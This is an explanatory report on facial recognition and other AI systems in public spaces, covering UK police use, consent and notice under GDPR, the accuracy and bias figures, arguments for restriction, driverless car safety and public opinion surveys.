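# Public opposition to AI in public spaces, and whether people consent to it through signs and terms of service

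## Which AI systems operate in public places, and what does it mean to consent to them?

Most AI systems in public places are cameras with software attached. Some search crowds for particular faces, some read number plates, and some steer vehicles or describe scenes to the wearer. Most of the people they record are bystanders, who do not use the system and have made no agreement about it. Operators often say that a sign gave warning or that somebody accepted the terms of service. Whether either amounts to consent depends on what the system does and how the law defines consent.

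A woman shopping in an English town might walk past a police van with a camera on its roof on the high street, then a second camera and a small notice at the supermarket door. In the checkout queue, the man behind her might be wearing smart glasses, which look like ordinary spectacles but contain cameras, microphones and usually an AI assistant. The police, the supermarket and the man would all have recorded her face without asking her.

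### How live facial recognition works

The van carries live facial recognition: software that compares the faces of people passing a camera, as they pass, with a list of wanted faces. At least 13 police forces had used it by December 2025, according to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Officers begin by compiling the list, or watchlist. It may include suspects, people wanted by the courts, and people who are missing or vulnerable. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), a glossary from the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes the watchlist as normally a small part of a much larger image collection, put together for one deployment. Then the camera starts, and the process runs like this:

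1. The software finds a face in the video. It can work only with faces inside a "zone of recognition", which is smaller than the camera's field of view. Dim light, a head covering or a downward glance can spoil the image.
2. It turns the face into a list of numbers, the biometric template. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* gives the distance between the eyes and the length of the jawline as examples of the measurements. That is a simplification: in current systems a neural network produces the numbers, and most of them match no feature that a person could name.
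3. It compares the template with those on the watchlist and calculates a score for how similar the faces are, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch explains.
4. If a score exceeds a threshold that the police have chosen, the system sends officers an alert with both pictures.
5. An officer compares the pictures and decides whether to approach the person.

The woman is not on the watchlist, so the system should blur her face and delete her template immediately. Officers delete the watchlist when the operation ends.

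Raising the threshold reduces the number of innocent passers-by who set off alerts but makes the system miss more wanted people, so describing its accuracy takes two figures. The true recognition rate is the share of watchlisted people walking past who trigger a correct alert. The false alert rate is the share of all passers-by who trigger an alert without being on the watchlist. In 2023 the independent National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. At those forces' settings, it found a true recognition rate of 89% and a false alert rate of, at worst, 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images. It found no statistically significant difference by age, gender or ethnicity at those settings, but warned that accuracy would fall if the police changed them.

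A false alert rate of 1 in 6,000 is measured per person scanned, not per alert. If 30,000 people walk past the van and ten of them are on the watchlist, the laboratory's figures imply about nine correct alerts and, at worst, five false ones, so more than a third of the alerts could identify the wrong person. If only one person in that crowd were on the watchlist, most of the alerts could be wrong.

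The officer's check is meant to catch these errors. The College of Policing counts a "false alert" when the operator rejects the match on screen, and a "confirmed false alert" when the mistake emerges only after an officer has engaged with the person. The government's guide presents the check as a safeguard that makes a wrongful arrest far less likely. Computer Weekly has published the criticism that the technology undermines the check by changing how suspicion forms. Both can be true, because an officer may reject many bad matches and still look more closely at a stranger the software has just flagged.

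### Stored footage, phones and other machines

Police more often use facial recognition after the event. Every force in England and Wales can do this, and together they run thousands of searches a month. An investigator starts with an image of an unknown face from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a doorbell or social media. The software compares it with custody photographs in the Police National Database and lists the most similar ones, and a trained operator decides whether any match. If someone robs the supermarket while the woman is inside, the police may collect footage that includes her, even if no van was ever on the high street. Officers in South Wales and Gwent can also photograph a person they have reason to speak to and check the face with an app.

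Unlocking a phone is a different operation, because the phone compares one face with one stored face and returns a yes or a no. The owner enrolled her face, chooses when to hold up the phone, and can switch the feature off. Passport gates at British airports make a similar one-to-one check against the passport photograph. The government's guide introduces facial recognition through these familiar uses, which is a little misleading as preparation for the van, because the woman on the high street did not enrol her face and cannot switch the system off.

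Other machines record the same streets for other reasons. Number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, convert each plate to text and check it against lists of wanted vehicles. Doorbell cameras film callers, and often the pavement and the neighbours. Driverless cars film their surroundings in order to steer, and delivery robots do much the same on the pavement. Smart glasses have a camera at eye level that goes wherever the wearer does.

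### What AI adds to a camera

A supermarket camera would also have recorded the woman twenty years ago, but she was protected mostly by the tedium of watching the tape. Software removes much of that work. The government's guide estimates that finding a suspect might take two weeks or more on average by traditional methods, but a few hours and sometimes minutes with facial recognition. The guide cites no study for this comparison, but facial recognition is almost certainly faster, and the time saving applies to any search an operator chooses to run.

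Identification also becomes easier, because a face can now lead to a name without anyone recognising it. Inference becomes easier too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, warned in its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020) that apparently insignificant footage can reveal a person's habits, and that pictures of identifiable people at a strike can reveal their politics. Smart glasses have changed quickly. In the 2010s they offered little more than a clumsy smartphone worn on the face, according to the Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law*, but current ones let wearers identify and ask about their surroundings in real time.

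Software can also change a camera's legal position. Under EU law, ordinary footage of a face is personal data, but it becomes biometric data only once it is processed technically in a way that allows unique identification. According to the EDPB, whether the special rules for biometric data apply depends on the system's purpose. They don't cover a system that only sorts passers-by into categories without singling anyone out, but they do cover one that recognises a returning shopper in order to show her more advertisements. The supermarket could therefore move from one set of rules to the other by installing new software on its existing camera, and customers looking at the camera would see no difference.

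### When a private shop is a public place

Under the EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, streets and supermarkets are both "publicly accessible spaces". The term covers any physical place, whoever owns it, that an undetermined number of people can enter. *Recital 19* lists shops, restaurants, banks, gyms, stadiums, stations, cinemas and parks among the examples. A place still qualifies if people must buy a ticket, register in advance or be over a certain age, provided that an undetermined number of people could meet the condition.

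The definition excludes offices and factories meant only for staff, prisons, border control and anything online. An unlocked gate does not make a place public if a sign forbids entry. Some buildings are mixed, such as a block of flats whose hallway leads to a doctor's office, so the answer depends on the particular place. The definition matters chiefly for the Act's limits on police use of facial recognition. Data protection law, rather than this definition, determines whether a shopkeeper may film customers.

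### The elements of valid consent

Most European arguments about consent start from the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, through a statement or a clear affirmative action. *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), explains each of these terms in turn. Britain kept the GDPR's definition of consent after leaving the EU, but the EDPB's guidance no longer binds British regulators.

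Consent is freely given only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that will not run unless its users share their location for advertising. Editing a photo does not require a location, so their agreement does not count as consent. The EDPB also thinks it unlikely that public authorities can rely on consent, because people usually have no realistic alternative to dealing with them. A town hall can still rely on it for an optional email list about roadworks, but it is harder to say that people choose to pass a police van on the only route to the shops.

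Consent is specific only if it covers a stated purpose, and an operator who later adds another purpose has to ask again. If the supermarket obtained consent to film for security, it could not use that consent for advertising. Consent is informed only if the person is told who is collecting the data and what for, in plain language and separately from the general terms and conditions. Consent also requires a clear act, so silence and boxes that the operator has ticked in advance do not count.

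Article 7 also requires the operator to be able to prove that the person consented and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. It discourages making a service conditional on data that the service does not need. Consent must be given before recording starts, which is difficult to arrange when a camera films people as they arrive.

The regulation may still change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on amending it in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

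### Express consent, implied consent and notice

In disputes about cameras, people use "consent" to mean three different things. Express consent means stating agreement outright. In one of the EDPB's examples, air passengers who want to board by facial recognition explicitly agree before registering their faces at a terminal. Implied consent is agreement that someone else infers from conduct, such as walking into a shop or continuing to use a website. Notice means only telling people that they are being recorded and why, without asking for a response.

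Under Recital 32 of the GDPR, which the EU's Court of Justice cited in *Orange Romania*, conduct can count as consent if it clearly indicates acceptance in its context. The EDPB suggests that waving at a smart camera might qualify, if the operator has explained that a wave signals agreement to a particular request. Consent is hard to infer from most conduct because the conduct has another explanation. A shopper, for example, enters a supermarket because she needs groceries. The EDPB therefore rejects "merely proceeding with a service" as a sign of agreement. It applies the same reasoning to people who walk into a marked area under surveillance, unless their entry meets all the ordinary conditions for consent.

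Operators still need to inform people, usually with a sign, whatever their justification for filming. In *Video devices & data protection* (2026), a summary for organisations, the EDPB recommends placing the sign at eye level, where people see it before they enter the monitored area. The sign should give the purpose of the filming, the operator's identity, people's rights and a way to find the full details. A supermarket could follow all of this advice and inform every customer without obtaining anyone's agreement.

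American law often lets companies use personal data unless the person objects. In California, for example, companies can sell and share personal data until the consumer opts out, though Illinois requires companies to get agreement before they collect biometric data. Video recording in public generally falls outside American privacy laws, according to the Atlantic Council. When a company says its users "consent", it may therefore mean something that a European regulator would not accept as consent.

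### Recording people without their consent

A camera can be lawful without the consent of the people it films, because consent is only one of six legal bases in the GDPR. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task and legitimate interests. The EDPB accepts consent as the basis for cameras only in exceptional cases, since a camera films many people at once and every one would have to agree.

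The supermarket will more likely rely on legitimate interests. To do so, it must have a real and lawful interest in filming, the filming must be necessary because alternatives such as better locks or a guard would not be enough, and the interests and rights of the people on camera must not outweigh its own. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a new shop can cite vandalism at neighbouring shops as evidence of its interest, but national crime statistics alone are not enough. A car park with repeated thefts may film during the hours when they happen. A restaurant may not film its toilets to check that they are clean. The woman can object to the filming, and the shop must then show compelling grounds to continue, but it never needs her agreement.

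If the supermarket adds facial recognition, it needs an exception to the general ban on processing sensitive data as well as a legal basis. For private operators, the EDPB expects that exception to be explicit consent in most cases, though another may apply. For example, a hotel may want its cameras to recognise VIP guests who have agreed to it. The system has to scan every face to find them, so the hotel needs consent from everyone it scans.

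Police operate the van under legal authority. In the EU, a separate directive governs police data. In England and Wales, forces run live facial recognition under common law powers, which come from court decisions, and use the photographs they hold under powers from Parliament. Statutes on data protection, human rights and equality limit both. In November 2026, the British government promised new legislation and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reported that businesses would get a separate code.

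British officials use "consent" in a collective sense. The government's survey report *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) appeals to "policing by consent", the tradition that the police depend on the public's general support. The public as a whole can give that support even if many people would refuse to be scanned.

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. The EDPB says this exemption covers a tourist who films a holiday and shows the result to friends. It does not cover a home camera that constantly records the street, or footage published to an unlimited audience online. If the man in the queue records a few seconds for himself, he may need no legal basis. He accepted the manufacturer's terms when he set up the glasses, but the woman has never seen them, and she will not know there is a recording to agree to unless she notices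 a small light.

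## What are the arguments for restricting AI in public places, and how strong are they?

Operators can often film people lawfully without asking them, so opponents need a reason beyond lack of consent to restrict the cameras. They argue that AI ends the anonymity of crowds, discourages protest, makes mistakes that affect some groups more than others, and gets extended from one purpose to another, and that people cannot avoid it. Driverless cars raise the separate worry that they will injure people. These arguments vary in strength, and several are convincing only against some kinds of system.

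### The anonymity of a crowd

Hundreds of people may see a woman's face on a busy street without knowing who she is. Finding out would take effort, and she relies on that when she visits a clinic, a mosque or a union meeting. Facial recognition removes most of that effort, so opponents conclude that the law should restrict it, even though being glanced at is harmless.

The best-known version of this argument is in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), by law professor Woodrow Hartzog and philosopher Evan Selinger. They treat privacy largely as a matter of how much effort it takes to get information. Information that is hard to find or understand is obscure, which keeps it fairly safe even if it isn't secret. A camera that identifies people by their faces makes information about them easy to find, so they lose protection even if no secret is revealed.

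Helen Nissenbaum, also a philosopher, explains the loss differently. Under her theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010), each social setting has norms about how information should flow, and a flow violates privacy when it breaks them. She describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves. A cashier who sees a shopper's face breaks no norm. If the shop sends an image of that face to a company that keeps a list of suspected thieves, the recipient and the terms have both changed, and it doesn't matter that the shopper never hid her face. Nissenbaum accepts that a practice may break an old norm and still be right if it serves the purposes of the setting better, so the police can still argue their case under her theory.

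Defenders of live facial recognition argue that people in public are already visible. A constable may stand on a corner with a photograph of a suspect and look at everyone who passes, and few would say the passers-by had lost anything. The Metropolitan Police add that their system keeps less than the constable would remember, because it deletes unmatched faces immediately (*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025).

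This is a good reply for the police van. If deletion works as the Met describes, the van leaves no record of where the woman went, and she is about as obscure afterwards as before. The reply is much weaker for systems that keep what they collect, such as CCTV that police can search later or smart glasses that upload video. Deletion is also only a policy, which an operator could change while leaving the same camera in place.

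### Deterring protest and speech

People with unpopular views can protest only if they are willing to be seen. Some may stay at home if they think the police can identify everyone there, and they cannot check who is on the watchlist or what data the police delete. The public then doesn't hear their views, even if the police arrest nobody. Opponents conclude that the police should at least not use facial recognition at demonstrations.

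In May 2026, London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition in a protest operation for the first time. Statewatch's *England* (2026), an article from a civil liberties group, reports that officers took cameras to an area of Camden that they expected people to pass through on the way to a march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson (Stephen Yaxley-Lennon).

Police routinely film demonstrations, as Statewatch notes, and may run facial recognition on the footage later. They might therefore identify a peaceful marcher afterwards even if the system in their van searches only for people on a list and deletes everyone else's data. This weakens any police argument that such a system gives peaceful marchers nothing to fear.

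There is decent evidence that surveillance in general deters people, but much less about street cameras in particular. The most direct evidence on cameras comes from the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor and surveyed about 1,100 Londoners for its 2019 report on live facial recognition. Among those aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would stay away from events where the police used the technology. But the question was hypothetical, and people often predict their own behaviour badly.

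Other researchers have measured behaviour, mostly online. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly and significantly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance. In an experiment for *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government might monitor them, then asked whether they would comment on a news post. The reminder made people less willing to speak if they accepted surveillance as necessary and thought they were in the minority. However, reading and commenting alone at a screen are quite different from joining a march, and Penney's data could not show why any particular reader stayed away.

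The strongest evidence about facial recognition specifically comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues matched local police purchases of the technology with records of unrest. Good weather normally increases protest, but it had a smaller effect where police had bought more facial recognition. The study can't show whether people stayed home because they feared the cameras or whether the police responded faster, and protesters in China risk far more serious consequences than those in London. Together these studies make some deterrence likely, particularly among people who already distrust the police. None of them measured how many people stay away from British marches because of police camera vans.

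### What the Metropolitan Police's figures show

The main argument for live facial recognition is that it leads to arrests. A scan takes a moment and most people don't notice it, and some of the people it finds are wanted for rape or domestic abuse. Supporters conclude that briefly scanning many people is justified because it catches a few dangerous ones.

The Met's annual report of October 2025 covers September 2024 to September 2025. In that period the cameras scanned more than three million faces, produced 10 false alerts and led to 962 arrests, over a quarter of them for offences involving violence against women and girls. The Met's announcement leaves out the total number of alerts, but if each arrest began with an alert, there must have been at least 972. Taking three million as the number of faces, the ratios are:

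- False alerts per face scanned: 10 ÷ 3,000,000, which is one in 300,000, or 0.0003%.
- False alerts per alert: 10 ÷ 972, which is about 1%. This is an upper limit, because more alerts would make the share smaller.
- Arrests per 100,000 faces: 962 ÷ 30, which is about 32. Put the other way round, the police scanned about 3,100 faces for each arrest.

The Met says its facial recognition system wrongly flags 0.0003% of the people it scans, so a passer-by is very unlikely to be picked out by mistake. Critics prefer to count arrests per face scanned, because this shows how many people the police scan without result. The local news site SW Londoner put that figure at three arrests for every 10,000 people in the 2025 calendar year. Both figures are correct, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. That share is very low, at 1% or less.

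It is also much better than the laboratory figures suggest. The National Physical Laboratory measured one false alert per 6,000 scans, a rate that would have produced about 500 false alerts in three million scans. A stricter threshold could explain much of the gap. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), the full report on the laboratory's test, recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64, slightly above the software's default of 0.6.

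But a system can produce few false alerts and still miss many of the wanted people who walk past it. In Mansfield's test, the system missed 11% of the listed people. Among those under 20 it missed 17%, partly because taller people hid them from the camera on the busiest day.

A low number of false matches does not show that facial recognition is useful. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 on a trial that had one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that a six-month pilot using cameras mounted on lampposts in Croydon, south London, also had one false alert, but 173 arrests.

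| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Arrests per 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 | about 32 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | almost 500,000 | 1 | 173 | about 35 |
| Essex Police, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | not given | 117 | about 5 |
| London rail trial | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 directly | 0 |

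The yield in Essex was about a sixth of the Met's. Watchlists, locations and the number of officers on hand probably all affect the yield, so one force's success is weak evidence that another force's van will do as well.

The Met also reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, but that comparison can't show whether the cameras caused the fall. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests take about 100 hours, so the cameras were running for only a small part of the six months. The arrests may have removed frequent offenders, or word of the cameras may have kept others away, but crime might have fallen anyway. Statewatch pointed out that the Met had not released the full evaluation.

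Finally, a correct alert can still be hard to justify, because a count of correct alerts doesn't measure whether the people on the watchlist should be there. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some were on the list so that officers could check whether they were obeying court orders. Those checks may be a good use of police time, but the public may judge three million scans differently when the purpose is not to catch fugitives.

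### Unequal error

A false alert from facial recognition software can lead an officer to stop an innocent person. If the software misidentifies Black people or women more often than others, they face more of those stops. Opponents argue that the police should not put a heavier burden on people because of their race or sex, and so should not use such software. Police and ministers reply that the gap in error rates closes at the right settings, and that an officer checks every match before acting.

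The worst results come from searches of stored images. The National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec, the software behind searches of the Police National Database, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), and a live system in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Both tests used images of the same 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. For the live test, the laboratory replayed video of the volunteers walking through real crowds in London and Cardiff. It searched about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, so every match was wrong.

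| Group | Cognitec, stored images, threshold 0.8 | Corsight, live, threshold 50 | Corsight, live, threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Black | 5.5% | 1.71% | 0.54% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 2.67% | 0.83% |

The two companies score similarity on different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean much. In the Cognitec test, a search with a Black woman's face returned a wrong match about 250 times as often as a search with a white person's. The real database holds about 19 million images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), so at the same threshold a real search should return more wrong candidates than a test search. The people at risk are those whose custody photographs are in the database, because one of them may resemble the suspect.

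Live systems can do much better. At threshold 55, only three volunteers set off false alerts with Corsight, too few for the laboratory to find a statistically significant difference between groups. At 63 there were none, though the share of listed people whom the system recognised fell from 89% to 83%. At 50 the difference was significant, and the laboratory expected about one in 375 Black women to trigger a false alert even with a watchlist of 18,000, a tenth of the size in the test. The guideline is fewer than one in 1,000. Ten people accounted for all 21 false alerts at threshold 50, so an average rate conceals the possibility that the same person might be wrongly flagged every time she walks to work.

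So the reply holds only if the police choose strict settings and keep to them. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep a biased setup for database searches after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that she was disappointed nobody had told the office about the bias earlier. The Home Office has since bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The new system made no false matches for any group across a range of thresholds in the National Physical Laboratory's test, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police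 facial recognition plan*.

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the Metropolitan Police's 10 false alerts on London's streets involved Black people. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but a simple calculation is less reassuring. Suppose that 40% of the people scanned were Black, as in the population of Thornton Heath, one of the more heavily Black areas where the Met has used its cameras. If everyone scanned had the same chance of a false alert, eight or more of the 10 would involve Black people only about once in 80 tries. Black people would have to make up roughly half of those scanned for the result not to be unusual by the normal 5% standard.

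That doesn't prove the algorithm is biased. False matches tend to pair people who look alike, so a watchlist with many Black people on it could produce the same pattern even if the software were equally accurate across racial groups. The Met may also have used a different test. But the sample is too small for critics to prove bias or for the Met to rule it out.

Equal accuracy would not make the burden of facial recognition equal, because the police choose where to use the cameras. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) cites research by Garbett, a Green politician, that found over half of the Met's 2024 deployments took place in areas with above-average Black populations. The Met says it sends the cameras to places with more crime. Both claims can be true, and residents of those places are also more likely to be victims. But they are scanned more,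 even when the software makes no mistakes. Statewatch, which wants to prohibit most police facial recognition, concedes that arguments about inaccuracy will persuade fewer people as the technology improves.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

None of the Met's false alerts led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people falsely flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. A stop can go worse than that, and Shaun Thompson took the Met to court over one. But the most serious known harms come from American police searching stored images.

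By June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of 15 people whom American police had wrongfully arrested after a false match. The ACLU gave this count in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), which announced a lawsuit by Robert Dillon. Police had arrested Dillon over a crime in a city he had never visited. According to the ACLU, they hid from the judge evidence that would have cleared him.

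Another of the 15, Kimberlee Williams, spent six months in jail over crimes in Maryland before prosecutors dropped the charges. Nobody had checked whether she could plausibly have been there, according to *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, an article from INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups. She lost her job because of the arrest, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*.

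These cases show how a second check can fail. INCLO notes that police put at least seven of the people on the ACLU's list into photo line-ups because the software had flagged them. The software picks out the person in a huge database who looks most like the culprit, and detectives then ask a witness whether they see a likeness too. A witness who says yes may only be noticing the same resemblance, so the answer may not be independent confirmation.

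Most people on the list are Black, but Dillon is white, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, so the problem isn't confined to one group. The total is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented cases by March 2026 and attributed them as much to human error as to the technology. Any such list probably misses cases, because defendants don't always learn that a match led police to them. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 15 arrests without knowing the number of searches.

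Defenders of the British system can fairly say that police treat a match as a lead and need other evidence before they act. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators mistook database matches for evidence, and that in a few cases officers relied on them too heavily, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, so even rare lapses would amount to many cases. The American arrests are therefore a strong argument for controls on database searches and a weaker one against live cameras, where the officer has the person in front of him and can ask for a name.

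### Spread to new purposes

Once a police force has cameras and software, each new use costs little. Officials who see one use succeed have good reason to try another, and the public rarely gets to vote on the change. Opponents conclude that society should refuse the first use, or at least set firm limits before the equipment is widespread.

Recent British history fits this description fairly well. In 2025 the government announced 10 facial-recognition vans for seven forces, and in January 2026 it promised to pay for 40 more. The Met, which had been using vans, put cameras on lampposts in October 2025 and used facial recognition at a protest the following May. In June 2026 it was preparing to bring the cameras to the West End and Soho, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). By November, 100 of its officers were testing handheld face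 scanning, which Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised as intrusive and done without consent.

Police now use the technology for more purposes, as well as in more places. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, the Met made 61 arrests and also stopped 30 registered sex offenders to check whether they were complying with their conditions. Three were not, but the other 27 had apparently done nothing wrong that day. Many people would still think a short check on a sex offender at a crowded festival was reasonable.

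The main reply to the concern about repeated extensions is that each one may be a good decision, and safeguards can stop those that aren't. The government's promised legislation could limit the watchlist to serious crimes, require a senior officer's approval or forbid use at protests.

Safeguards have a mixed record so far. The laboratory's tests exposed the bias in database searches, and the Home Office responded with new software and an inspection. But forces successfully resisted a more accurate setting, and the inspectors found that police had kept custody images they should have deleted. Because the police largely apply these rules to themselves, the failures support statutory limits enforced by an outside body, but they don't show that every use must stop. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, called for effective regulation in a response to the government's consultation.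 He listed others who go further, including Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who want a moratorium.

### No way to avoid the system

People can't leave their faces at home the way they can leave a phone. Someone who turns back at a police sign about face scanning may have to give up her errand, and someone who covers her face may attract the attention she hoped to avoid, so walking past the camera does not show that she accepts the scan. Some scholars go further and argue that nobody can validly consent to face surveillance. Garbett concludes that the authorities in a democracy should not monitor people without suspicion of wrongdoing.

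Yet people put up with many things in public that they can't refuse. Airport staff search every passenger's bag, and number-plate readers check every car. An opt-out would also defeat the purpose of looking for wanted people, since they would use it to avoid being found. The lack of a choice may be acceptable, as it is at the airport, if the scan is short, the data is deleted and the police catch dangerous offenders.

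This reply works only for systems with a public purpose important enough to override a refusal. It may justify a search for a rape suspect, but not a shop recognising returning customers to advertise to them, because the shop could offer a loyalty card instead and lose little. Police who rely on this reply can no longer say that people consented by choosing to walk past a sign. They have to show that the search is worth imposing on everyone, which brings back the question of how many arrests, and for which crimes, justify three million scans.

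### Physical risk from driverless cars

The possible harm from driverless cars is physical. A company puts an experimental machine on public roads to earn money. Passengers accept terms of service, but pedestrians can be hurt without having agreed to anything. Critics conclude that companies should not run these cars without the approval of local residents.

Self-driving cars have killed and injured people on public roads. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

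But human drivers also endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and far more often in total. If consent were necessary, nobody could drive. A fairer test is whether the new risk is larger than the one it replaces. In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo was assessing its own product, but it had to report its crashes to a federal regulator, and the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

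If figures like these hold up, pedestrians given the choice would probably prefer driverless cars to cars with human drivers. The argument from consent then applies mainly to early trials, when nobody yet knows how safe a car is and pedestrians are in effect part of the test. Residents may also reasonably ask who is responsible for a crash when there is no driver. But crashes can be counted and compared with those of human drivers. There is no similar baseline for the loss of anonymity, which is one reason the dispute over cameras is harder to settle with data.

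## How many people object, and to which uses?

Few people in Britain want the police to stop using facial recognition altogether. In the most reliable survey, 64% supported police use and 11% opposed it. Many more people object when a shop runs the system or the purpose is advertising, and large majorities want limits or a warning even when the police run it. Most of these surveys are about facial recognition. Much of the visible opposition to driverless cars, delivery robots and AI gadgets consists of vandalism, protests and petitions, which are harder to interpret than survey results.

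### What the main surveys found

The 64% figure comes from the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, published in December 2025. The researchers invited a random sample from a panel of people recruited by address, so people with strong feelings about cameras could not volunteer themselves. About 40% of those invited took part. Only 14% of respondents strongly supported police use, while 49% "tended to" support it and about a quarter took neither side. Support ranged from 81% among people who trusted the police completely to 30% among those who did not trust them at all. Young adults, Black respondents and graduates were more likely to oppose it.

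Two other British surveys gave similar results. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, a poll with the Daily Mail, found 64% support for the government's plan to fund 40 camera vans. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found 63% of adults comfortable with police facial recognition.

Other results seem to conflict with these. Respondents to a survey in the Scottish Police Authority's *Live Facial Recognition Report* (2025) split almost evenly. The Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology?* (2026) found that more Londoners opposed police use of AI than supported it. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, found in its *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2026* (2026) that most people were comfortable with police using face matching, but almost none were comfortable with advertisers using it. *Police use of facial recognition technology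 in the UK*, a survey by King's College London with the campaign group Liberty, found that many people did not know how little law governs the technology.

| Survey and sponsor | Fieldwork | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office | January 2025 | 3,920, England and Wales | Support or oppose facial recognition in policing? | 64% support, 11% oppose |
| ICO | February 2025 | 3,216, UK | Comfortable with police using facial recognition? | 63% comfortable |
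| Scottish Police Authority, Police Scotland and Scottish Biometrics Commissioner | April to May 2025 | 2,694, open to anyone | Comfortable with Police Scotland using live facial recognition? | 49% comfortable, 48% uncomfortable |
| King's College London and Liberty | June 2025 | over 2,000, UK | Comfort with different uses, watchlists, safeguards and the law | "Significant gaps" in knowledge of the law |
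| Ipsos and Daily Mail | February 2026 | 970, England and Wales | Support or oppose 40 new vans to find wanted criminals? | 64% support, 17% oppose |
| OAIC | March 2026 | 1,504, Australia | Comfortable with police using your biometric information for public safety? | 57% comfortable |
| Police Foundation | June 2026 | over 1,000, London | Support or oppose police using AI "generally"? | 33% support, 40% oppose |

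### Why the Scottish result was so close

Scots may not be more hostile than other people in Britain. Anyone could fill in the Scottish survey, and people with strong views are more likely to bother. Gordon McCreadie, a senior Police Scotland officer, called it "not representative", according to Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland*. The ICO's survey is a better guide because it included at least 500 people from each nation of the UK. Comfort with police use was fairly similar in all four. But the ICO asked about facial recognition of every kind, and the live version tends to be less popular than searches of stored images, which could explain part of the difference between the two surveys.

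About 60% of respondents to the Scottish survey were comfortable with each of three specific uses: where the risk of sexual offending or violence against women was high, at transport hubs to find missing or vulnerable people, and at indoor events that terrorists might attack. Futurescot's *Police Scotland to press ahead with live facial recognition technology* reported that a deputy chief constable later called these answers "really positive for us". But the police can't cite the 60% if the sample is too skewed for critics to cite the 48%.

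The rise from 49% to about 60% is still informative, since the same people gave both answers. In London, the Police Foundation likewise found that respondents were against police AI "generally", but at least 60% supported almost every concrete use it described, such as linking crimes or identifying repeat offenders. People asked about "AI" in the abstract have to imagine what the police might do with it, and some will imagine the most harmful uses.

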